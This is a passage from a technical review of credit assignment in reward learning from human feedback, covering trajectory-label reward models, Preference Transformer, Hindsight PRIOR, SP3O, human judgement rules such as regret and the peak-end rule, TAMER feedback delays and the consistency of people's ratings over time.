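| Second possibility | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** | −½ |

In the first case, the restart fixes the faulty server and does no harm to a healthy one. In the second, the faulty server would have recovered without the restart, and restarting a healthy one would have broken it. Both cases produce the same log, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart, however many runs it contains. Recording the fault as well wouldn't be enough, because the log would still contain no run in which the agent left a faulty server alone.

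This problem is worse than the freedom to split 6 in different ways. Shaping changes the step rewards but not the advantages. Here the sign of the effect is unknown, so training could discourage an action that saves the server half the time. Few methods address the problem directly. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang audited in full, 10 explicitly address hidden parts of the state and 19 explicitly address the difficulty of replaying a trajectory from the middle.

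## Tests in simulated tasks where the true reward is known

A simulator avoids the problem of an incomplete log because it can restore any earlier state, including the hidden parts. The experimenter also wrote the reward function, so the correct score for every step is known. Researchers can train a reward model only on judgements of whole trajectories or clips, then compare the step scores it learns with the true ones. More often, they check indirectly by training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its performance under the true one. This tests the step scores less strictly, because a shaped reward can have quite different step scores and the same optimal policy.

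Neither check shows how people judge, because in most of these experiments a script produces the labels from the true reward. The script often adds up the rewards in each clip and chooses the clip with the larger sum, which makes the partial-return account of preferences true by construction. A good result means that the method works if people judge as the script does.

### When an earlier step changes what a later one is worth

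In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built five tasks in which the reward for a step depends on what came before it. In the Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. It earns 1 point for each step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key in another zone. The reward model's input contains the agent's position but nothing about the key, so two steps in the treasure zone can have identical inputs but different rewards, one 0 and the other 1.

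A reward model that uses only the current step can't get this right. Suppose that the data contain equal numbers of the four kinds of trajectory below, that a visit to the key zone takes one step and a visit to the treasure takes 40, and that steps elsewhere score zero. The scores that minimise the squared error in the totals are then 13.3 for the key step and 0.33 for each treasure step.

| Trajectory | True total | Best prediction from positions alone |
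|---|---|---|
| Visits neither zone | 0 | 0 |
| Collects the key only | 0 | 13.3 |
| Visits the treasure without the key | 0 | 13.3 |
| Collects the key, then visits the treasure | 40 | 26.7 |

An agent trained on these scores would stand in the key zone for the whole episode, collecting 13.3 points a step, and never go to the treasure. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the true total depends on a combination of two events, which a sum of separate scores for positions can't represent.

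Early and colleagues add a memory $h$, which the model updates at every step and uses to set the reward:

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

$G$ is the total for the trajectory. In the Key task, the ideal memory is 0 until the agent enters the key zone and 1 from then on. The model has to learn both the update rule $\delta$ and the reward $R$ from totals alone. Early and colleagues treat this as multiple instance learning, in which a label belongs to a "bag" of items and the learner must infer each item's contribution. Their models use an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

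The dataset for the Key task contained 5,000 trajectories of random movement, half of which reached the treasure with the key. A script labelled each trajectory with its exact total reward. The table gives mean squared errors on trajectories not used to train the models, averaged over ten repeats.

| Model | Error in the total | Error in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the current step only | 7.764 | 0.011 |
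| LSTM that predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each step's reward | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as an extra input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicts the total reward was the most accurate on totals, but its step rewards were almost as wrong as those of the model without a memory. The researchers calculated these step rewards from the differences between its predictions after successive steps. Errors in the intermediate predictions act like a shaping potential, so training on totals never corrects them. A reward model's accuracy on whole trajectories is therefore poor evidence of how accurately it assigns credit to single steps. The other two LSTMs output a reward at every step during training, which cut the step error to a fifth or less.

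Policies trained on the last model's rewards came closest to those trained on the true reward. These agents also received the model's memory as input, which mattered because agents trained on the true reward without information about hidden conditions, such as whether they held the key, performed poorly. The result also held with moderate label noise. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best model did as badly as the memoryless one did with perfect labels.

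Results were less reassuring on the hardest task, a modified Lunar Lander in which the craft must stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. Many training runs got stuck, and the published errors cover only the best five of ten. The stuck models assigned negative rewards to more steps, although the true reward is never negative, and offset them with larger positive rewards on other steps. Jia and colleagues' theorem limits such cancelling errors when its conditions hold. Early and colleagues reduced the problem by discouraging negative outputs, which they could do because they knew the true reward. A developer working with human verdicts wouldn't know which signs to rule out.

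Even a perfectly recovered reward does not complete the credit assignment. The true reward for collecting the key is 0, although the treasure gives no reward without it. Credit for collecting the key has to come from the value function, whose estimate of expected reward jumps when the agent picks up the key.

### Learning a weight for each step

A reward model for text can already take earlier sentences into account, because its input includes them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, brought a similar design to simulated robots and added a second element. Their model scores a clip as

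$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, \hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. The weights come from attention, the mechanism that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence. Each of the $H$ steps divides one unit of attention among all the steps, and $w_t$ is the average share that step $t$ receives. The weights therefore sum to 1.

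The tasks were steering a four-legged robot through mazes, making two simpler robots hop or walk, and moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers themselves compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset. A script also labelled clips using the benchmark's own reward. For comparison, the researchers trained an LSTM adapted from Early and colleagues' design and a reward model that uses only the current step. The table gives the resulting policies' average performance under the benchmark's reward. A score of 100 means expert level in the first two rows and a perfect success rate in the third.

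| Tasks | Labels | Current step only | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Mazes | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

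With human labels, Preference Transformer had the best average in all three groups, and in the mazes it scored twice as high as either alternative. With scripted labels, the LSTM did best at hopping and walking. The source of the labels can therefore change which method looks best. Kim and colleagues found that the scripted labels often differed from the human ones, and they warn that tests with scripted labels can mislead. In one pair, the scripted label favoured the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, while the person preferred the one still on its feet. The human results are also an imperfect test of reward recovery, because the judges were not quite following the benchmark's reward. They were told to mark down a fallen robot even if it had got further.

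These scores give little evidence about the weights. Preference Transformer differs from the current-step model in its memory, its type of network and its weights, so any of them could explain the gain. Moreover, Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the judges' choices, then train the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone. Dropping the weights can reverse the ranking of two clips. Suppose one clip has rewards of 3, 1 and 1 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has rewards of 2, 2 and 2 with equal weights. The weighted scores are 2.6 and 2, so the model predicts that people prefer the first clip, but the rewards add up to 5 and 6, so training favours the second.

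### Taking the weights from a world model

In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) use attention from a different network to influence the reward itself. They train a world model, a transformer that predicts the next state from the preceding states and actions, and record what share of its attention goes to each step of a clip. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, sets a target for each step by multiplying its share by the total reward that the reward model currently predicts for the clip. If the total is 6 and the shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the targets are 3, 1.2 and 1.8. An extra term in the loss pulls the step rewards towards these targets, while the usual term fits the preferences. Their earlier *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022) used a similar transformer but matched the relative sizes of the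 step rewards to its attention, without dividing up a total.

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with scripted labels and five repeats of each. They compared it with PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm on which they built it, and with three other extensions of PEBBLE. Scores are averaged over the course of training, so faster learning also raises them, and a score of 1 means matching an agent trained directly on the true reward. Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on the robot-arm tasks, against 0.56 for PEBBLE, and 0.59 on locomotion, against 0.48. One of the other extensions beat it on a walking task by 0.66 to 0.60. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

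Verma and Metcalf describe these gains as recovering more reward, but they measured how well policies performed. The script's verdicts depended only on sums of true step rewards, so Verma and Metcalf could have compared each step's share of attention directly with its actual contribution to the verdict.

### Whether attention measures a step's contribution

Verma and Metcalf call a state's importance in predicting the future a strong proxy for its contribution to a preference. Their tests of variations on their method give this some support. Dividing the predicted total equally among the steps worked only about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, so the attention shares seem to carry useful information. But exaggerating the differences between the shares brought no further gain, and when they made the attention term so strong that it outweighed the preferences, the agent learned nothing.

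The Key task shows why prediction and contribution can come apart. The agent's next position depends on its current position and its move, and holding the key has no effect on either. A world model that predicts positions therefore has no reason to attend to the moment when the agent collects the key, although that moment decides whether the treasure is worth anything. (Hindsight PRIOR's reward model would fail on this task anyway, since it scores each step without a memory.)

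Attention shares also can't be negative, so when the predicted total is positive, every step gets a positive target, including a mistake the robot recovered from. If the mistake matters a lot for predicting what comes next, it may get the largest target in the clip. The preference term can correct this, but only if the comparisons contain enough similar mistakes.

The direct evidence for the causal reading consists of examples. Kim and colleagues show one clip in which the weight rises sharply as the robot turns towards the goal and another in which it does so as the robot flips over. Verma and Metcalf show their world model attending to the launch point of a jump in the game Montezuma's Revenge. These moments are plausible, but a causal test would require changing the step. Researchers could replay it with a different action to see its effect on the outcome, or alter it in the clip and ask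 the judge again to see its effect on the verdict. Neither paper reports such a test of its weights. Verma and Metcalf say that different people may attach importance to different states, and that they don't expect attention to match a person's reward function. The same doubt applies to methods that use attention to divide a language model's score among its tokens.

### Learning from clips without a reward model

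*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses no step rewards. Its algorithm samples trajectories from the current policy, cuts them into segments of equal length and collects repeated judgements of each pair of segments. If 40 out of 50 judgements favour the first segment, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. At the start of an update, every action in the first segment gets a weight of +1.39 and every action in the second gets −1.39, before normalisation. Credit is uniform within a segment, as it is within a whole response under GRPO, but different segments of the same trajectory can get different credit. Because the method learns no step scores that could be compared with the true reward, it can only be evaluated by the policy's performance.

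The simulated judge follows the bootstrapped-return account. In the robot experiments, the script used the actual rewards from the rest of the run as the judge's forecast, so the judgements relied on information that a person watching a short clip wouldn't have.

Segment length involves a compromise. Suppose a judge views $N$ steps in total, divided into segments of length $L$, and the forecast is wrong by at most $\nu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy on these segments is at most

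$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Using longer segments reduces their number, which increases the first term, but it also moves the forecast further into the future, where discounting shrinks its errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening segments from 5 steps to 20 doubles the first term and cuts the second from $0.96\nu$ to $0.83\nu$. In a simulated running task, Assmus and colleagues found that the best segment length increased with the number of steps the judge could view, as the formula predicts.

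Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other algorithms that learn from preferences without a reward model, all of which compare whole trajectories. They used three simulated robots, with 100 repeats per setting. In the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three algorithms on every robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tried, so it had three chances to win on each robot. The researchers also equalised the number of steps the judge viewed rather than the number of judgements. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the 45 trajectory pairs that two of the other algorithms used per update correspond to 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. At 50 judgements per pair, SP3O would need 112,500 judgements for one update and more than 11 million for the full 100 updates. The researchers acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain.

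They also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the judge and treating each sentence as a segment. SP3O clearly beat online DPO, a version of DPO that uses fresh responses, and did about as well as P3O, the whole-response algorithm on which it builds. When the researchers lengthened the training responses from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O needed fewer updates to reduce toxicity, while the other two needed more. Toxicity suits this design because a judge can rate most sentences on their own, whereas a sentence in a proof may be worthless without an earlier one.

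## How people combine many steps into one judgement

A script adds up the rewards in a clip because it is programmed to. To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues taught a group of people a task with known rewards and then asked them to compare clips. In the task, a delivery van moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Each move loses 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, a coin adds 1 point, and a roadblock subtracts 1.

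The participants came from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They learned these rewards as sums of money, drove the van in practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes each. The researchers discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They designed the task so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is usually hard to find. The participants therefore couldn't follow regret exactly, since it depends on the best available actions.

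### Looking beyond the clip

The table gives the average loss of three models on these choices. This is the loss that developers minimise when they fit a reward model, and lower is better.

| How the model predicts a choice | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 |
| By partial return | 0.62 |
| By regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts the choices better than partial return, but not by much. The losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57% under regret and 54% under partial return. (No model could reach zero, because participants could also answer that two routes were equally good.)

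Knox and colleagues also looked at pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount. People still tended to favour the route that left the van better placed than it had been at the start, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they were considering more than the rewards in the clip. But moves in this task are deterministic, so regret depends only on those rewards and on how much the van's position improves or worsens. It is therefore unclear from these data whether people were judging the driver's decisions or the situation the van ended up in.

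The researchers then learned reward functions from random subsets of the preferences and worked out the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random.

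### Asking people to judge differently

If people don't judge by the rule that the algorithm assumes, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery task of the same kind. One experiment displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it. This is only a proof of concept, since nobody knows the true reward in practice. Another experiment taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it when choosing. A third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

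The table shows how often people chose the route that the target rule favours, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
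| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four control groups matched regret more often than partial return. This agrees with the earlier study, and it left less room to move people further towards regret. Participants also seemed to find regret the more natural standard. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 6.3 after regret training and 4.2 after partial-return training.

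Regret is harder to calculate than partial return. In a new game about a spaceship, people who had learned partial return kept using it, but regret training had no effect. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in their calculations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to fatigue and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

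Changing the question took the least effort of the interventions and had the weakest effect. It raised the match with partial return by ten percentage points but had no measurable effect on the match with regret. The researchers' summary lists a slight gain in accuracy for regret, but their detailed figures show a slight fall. The training results also partly reflect wording, because the trained groups saw questions that named the quantity to use, such as the "score so far". The significance tests treat each choice as independent, although each person made about 50, so they probably overstate the strength of the evidence from groups of nine or ten people.

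In a follow-up, the van could enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random, so a good decision could have a bad outcome, as with the lottery ticket. In this setting, regret and the change in expected return differ. The control group's choices matched regret 65.9% of the time and the change in expected return 67.8% of the time, which is too close to show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Neither of two reworded questions shifted people's choices significantly in the intended direction.

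Making judges follow the assumed rule led to better policies in most of the experiments, but not all. When the algorithm assumed partial return, the choices of people trained on partial return led to worse policies than the control group's, even though they fitted that assumption much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, which remain even when the judge follows the rule perfectly.

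### Rating each turn and rating the conversation

Nobody knows the true reward of each turn in a conversation, so researchers ask people to judge both single turns and whole conversations, then compare the two. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of collecting these judgements, using versions of the chatbot BlenderBot. In one method, people chatted with the bot and chose between replies from two models at every turn. In another, people read two finished conversations and said which bot they would rather talk to for a long time. The table shows how often people favoured the standard 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot over three alternatives. The turn figures leave out the opening reply, which was usually a greeting.

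| Alternative model | Choosing a reply at each turn | Choosing between whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, without training on dialogue | 82% | 70% |
| Same model, without a minimum reply length | 67% | 77% |
| 90 million parameters | 52% | 56% |

Judgements of single replies show a clearer preference when one model often gives replies that make no sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies are obvious during a conversation but easier to miss in a transcript. Judgements of whole conversations show a clearer preference for longer replies, perhaps because the difference in length is easier to see when two conversations are side by side. A developer who switched methods would therefore train for somewhat different qualities. The unit of judgement is not the only difference between the methods, since the people who judged single replies were taking part in the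 conversation and the others were only reading.

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had the same people rate both individual replies and whole conversations. They used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five annotators rated each conversation as if the recommender were an AI system. The annotators first rated three selected replies for relevance and interest. They then rated the whole conversation on a new page and couldn't go back to the previous one.

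The two turn ratings together accounted for 58% of the variation in overall satisfaction. Four ratings of the whole conversation, such as whether the system understood the request and completed the task, accounted for 83%, and adding the turn ratings raised this only to 84%. Part of the gap arises because annotators rated only three replies per conversation, and because "completed the task" is already close to an overall verdict. Still, 43% of the replies that annotators judged irrelevant came from conversations they found satisfactory overall.

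### Whether later turns count for more

Smith and colleagues also asked people to mark each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, and to score the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. Across the six turns, marks on later replies generally predicted the final score more strongly, which the researchers interpret as a possible recency bias, in which people remember the latest turns best. Siro and colleagues found that a successful recommendation in the last turn they examined counted more than earlier ones. About 11% of the annotators' comments gave success at the end as a reason for the rating.

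Both results could occur without a bias. Conversations with BlenderBot begin with greetings, which give people little to judge, so the early marks may contain less information about the bot. A film recommendation that the user accepts at the end completes the task. If a search fails twice and then succeeds, a judge who cares only about whether the user got what they wanted will give the last turn the most weight, even if they remember the earlier failures. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of the outcome, an experiment would have to move the same good or bad reply to different points in a conversation while keeping the final result the same.

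A reward model should give the last turn more credit if people weighted it more heavily because it solved the problem. But if they did so because they had forgotten the earlier turns, the model will learn to overrate whatever usually comes last, such as a friendly summary or an offer of further help.

### Participants and outside annotators

The person who talks to a chatbot and the person who later rates the transcript may also combine turns differently. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) studied 687 spoken conversations between users and a voice assistant. The users rated their own conversations. An annotator later marked whether each of the assistant's replies had a problem and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

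In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), the average of the annotators' marks agreed reasonably well with the annotators' own overall ratings (a correlation of 0.50), but not with the users' ratings (0.16). Software estimates of the mood of the users' utterances correlated better with the users' ratings (0.38).

Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that annotators could reread the conversation, while users had only heard it and may have forgotten parts. *What is wrong with you?* adds that annotators who read a transcript miss tone of voice. Another explanation is that the annotators supplied both numbers in the comparison that gave 0.50, so this figure partly measures whether people agree with themselves. The users never marked individual replies, so nobody knows how well their own marks would have predicted their ratings.

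Ghazarian and colleagues also report that later turns in a conversation affect the overall rating more than earlier ones. They published ConTurE, a dataset of turn ratings for 119 written conversations, but their comparison of users and annotators comes from spoken conversations. If a developer hires annotators to label turns, those labels may not explain the users' overall ratings.

### The peak-end rule

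Psychologists have a more specific account of how people summarise an experience. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier had people hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one.

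A judge who adds up the pain would never choose the longer trial, because it contains all the pain of the shorter one and some more. The *peak-end rule* explains the choice by assuming that people remember roughly the average of the most intense moment and the final one:

$$\text{remembered intensity} \approx \frac{\text{peak} + \text{end}}{2}$$

Under the peak-end rule, remembered pain is predicted by averaging the pain at its worst and at the end. If the pain is 8 throughout a short trial and falls from 8 to 5 by the end of a long one, the predicted remembered pain is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. Duration isn't part of the formula, and psychologists call people's disregard for it duration neglect. Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in 1996 among patients who reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later ratings depended mainly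 on the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, and little on how long the procedure had taken.

Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 results from such research in a meta-analysis, *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (2022). The peak and the end together correlated at about 0.58 with people's later evaluations, and duration had almost no effect. But the average over all moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end. In everyday experiences these quantities tend to rise and fall together, so a correlation can't show which of them people use. The cold-water experiment is stronger evidence because it set them against each other.

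If people judged AI behaviour by the peak-end rule, averaging the best moment and the last, training would credit the wrong steps. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, estimate a score for each trajectory from comparisons and then divide it equally among the time steps, because nobody knows in advance which steps earned it. Suppose the four turns of a conversation deserve 2, 9, 2 and 7 points. Their average is 5, but a judge who follows the peak-end rule gives the conversation 8, and would prefer it to one in which every turn deserves 6. Dividing the credit equally then treats each turn as if it deserved 8, including the two poor ones. Other conversations can correct this only if poor turns often appear in them without a memorable peak or a good ending.

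The studies of AI behaviour described so far don't test the rule. Knox and colleagues compared clips of equal length, for which a sum and an average give the same ranking, so their comparisons could not reveal duration neglect. Smith and colleagues tested whether a turn's position affects its influence, but their annotators marked replies only as good or not, so the most intense moment can't be identified.

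*Viola* (2021), a paper on a voice chatbot, came closer. It used software to estimate the user's mood at each turn, then compared the best turn, the worst turn and the last one to three turns with users' ratings. It found no correlation for any of these, or for the average over the whole conversation. The paper calls the analysis preliminary because it covered only 12 days in which the chatbot hardly changed. Since even the average showed no correlation, the mood estimates may have been too poor to test any rule. A good test would resemble the cold-water experiment, with people rating every turn of two conversations, one with the higher total and the other with the better peak and end.

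### Signals given while behaviour unfolds

People can give feedback during a task instead of waiting until the end. In TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches an agent and gives positive or negative signals as it acts. This creates a different credit assignment problem, because the agent keeps acting while the trainer notices something, judges it and presses a button. The signal therefore probably refers to something the agent did a moment earlier.

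TAMER handles this with a probability distribution $f_{\text{delay}}$ over the trainer's reaction time, which, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), draws on research into how quickly people respond in visual search tasks. If an action lasted from time $t^s$ to $t^e$ and the signal came at time $t^f$, the action's credit is the probability that the signal referred to it:

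$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\, dt$$

*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) follows Knox and Stone's suggestion of a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If 0.28 is a scale in seconds, the average delay is 0.56 seconds. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a version that uses neural networks, instead treats every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. For an agent that acts every half-second, the two choices give quite different weights:

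| When the action took place | Gamma distribution | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 seconds before the signal | 53% | 8% |
| 0.5 to 1 second | 34% | 13% |
| 1 to 1.5 seconds | 10% | 13% |
| 1.5 to 2 seconds | 2% | 13% |
| More than 2 seconds | 1% | 53% |

The gamma distribution assigns nearly nine tenths of the credit to the last second, while the uniform distribution assigns more than half to actions that get almost no credit under the gamma distribution. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the choice of distribution as largely unexplored.

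Designers can also apply the weights in different ways. Suppose the trainer gives a signal of +1 and an action has a weight of 0.34. One method adjusts the model until its predicted ratings for the recent actions, multiplied by their weights, add up to +1. More than one set of ratings can meet this condition, as with a sum of step scores. Another method multiplies the signal by the weight and adds the result, 0.34, to the action's target. *Deep TAMER* uses the full +1 as the action's target but weights the example by 0.34 in training, so a less certain link between the signal and the action reduces the example's influence without lowering the target.

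Late feedback can fail to help an agent that ignores the delay. In a maze experiment in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding human feedback to the ordinary reward helped the agent when the feedback was immediate. When the feedback came late, the agent did no better than one without any human feedback.

The weights correct only for the trainer's reaction time. In the original TAMER, the agent picks the action it expects to get the best immediate rating and ignores later ratings, as if the trainer had already considered what each action would lead to. This works if the signals resemble advantages. According to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), it leads to a bad policy if the trainer rewards only what has just been achieved. For example, if a trainer gives a positive signal only when a robot reaches the door, the steps across the room get no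 credit, because they lie outside the window and the agent doesn't plan ahead.

### What happens before someone steps in

A person who supervises a robot can also stop it and show it what to do instead. The timing of the correction can indicate how the person's opinion changed beforehand. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) compares two hypotheses about the period before a correction. It uses 876 corrections from an earlier experiment, in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down.

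- *Monotonic decline.* The person's opinion of the robot's behaviour gets worse from moment to moment until they step in.
- *Peak, then drop.* The robot at first seems to be making progress, so the person's opinion rises to a peak and then falls until they step in.

Wang and Fitzgerald turned each hypothesis into preferences between neighbouring moments. Under monotonic decline, every moment is better than the next one. Under the other hypothesis, moments get better until a peak, whose position the algorithm has to estimate, and then get worse. The researchers trained a neural network to score moments to match these preferences. They then tested whether the scores helped with two tasks, working out the robot's intended goal and forecasting how soon the person would step in.

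Monotonic decline did better than peak-then-drop both at forecasting when a correction would come and at inferring goals. Its forecasts were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.11 seconds. Its error on goals, measured as the divergence between the inferred and correct distributions of goals, was 0.16 compared with 0.24, though the margins of uncertainty overlap slightly. Shuffling the scores made both models' forecasts worse, so the order of the scores contains information about when a correction will come.

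This is weak evidence about what went on in people's minds. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried a version of monotonic decline that compares all pairs of moments instead of only neighbouring ones. If each moment is worse than the one before, it is also worse than all earlier ones, so both versions express the same hypothesis. Yet the all-pairs version was wrong by 1.14 seconds. How the researchers turned the hypothesis into training data therefore affected the forecasts more than which of the two hypotheses they chose. The peak model also had a harder task, since it had to locate the peak as well as learn the scores.

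Every trajectory in the data ends in a correction, so a score that simply falls over time would fit the declining hypothesis and could help with forecasting, even if it did not reflect the person's opinion. Runs that people watched to the end without stepping in would provide a check, because a measure of opinion should not keep falling on those runs.

Wang and Fitzgerald cite the peak-end rule as the motivation for peak-then-drop, but peak-then-drop doesn't test the rule either. The rule describes which moments dominate a person's verdict after an experience is over, and both of their hypotheses are about how an opinion develops while the person is still watching. The forecasts do suggest that the relevant history can be longer than a reaction time. They used the last ten seconds of scores and were most accurate when the older scores kept their full weight. TAMER's gamma window would give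 almost all the credit for a correction to the second or two before it, even if the robot had started to go wrong much earlier.

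## Whether people change their evaluations later

A person can change their mind about a model's behaviour long after it is over. Developers usually collect one judgement of each response or pair of responses and treat it as the person's opinion. If the person would answer differently two days later, the developer has to decide which answer to train on, and that depends on why the answer changed.

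Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a workplace policy and rates the answer 5 out of 5 for trust on Monday, but 3 on Wednesday. The change could be random inconsistency, if the user was wavering between the two scores all along. It could reflect a shifted standard, if the user has seen better answers since then and now expects more. It could come from new information, if the user learned that the employer had repealed the policy before the chatbot answered. Or it could come from knowledge of the outcome, if the user followed the advice and saw how things turned out.

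A simple formula helps to keep these causes apart:

$$y_t = q(I_t) - c_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the person's rating at time $t$, $q(I_t)$ is how good the answer seems given the information $I_t$ they have by then, $c_t$ is the standard they apply, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. Inconsistency changes only $\varepsilon_t$, and a shifted standard changes only $c_t$. New information and outcomes both change $I_t$, but an outcome also depends on luck.

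| Cause of the change | How an experiment can isolate it | Which judgement to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | The same person judges the same material twice, before anything else can change | Neither; the average is better than either |
| Shifted standard | People with different earlier experience judge the same behaviour | Depends on which standard the developer wants |
| New information | Some people receive a relevant fact before judging again, and others don't | Usually the later one |
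| Knowledge of the outcome | People judge the same decision after a good or a bad result | Depends on what the result reveals about the decision |

### How often people contradict themselves

Some ratings would change even if nothing had happened in between, so random inconsistency is the baseline. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it for comparisons of language-model answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to details of the participant's life and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. The table shows test-retest agreement, which is how often they preferred the same answer both times.

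| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Agreement of 68% sounds close to guessing, but it is compatible with fairly firm preferences. If a person chooses answer A with probability $p$ on each occasion, independently, the two choices match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

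This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 points in the Bradley-Terry model. The same calculation gives a $p$ of about 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones. If the errors on the two days are independent, even a perfect reward model can't correctly predict a new judgement of these pairs more than 80% of the time.

The calculation treats every mismatch as a reversal, but participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be preferences that weakened rather than reversed. The sample is also small. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% range is about 41% to 74% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones, so the difference between them could be chance. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, and the researchers relied on the difference when they decided to test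 their reward model only on strong preferences.

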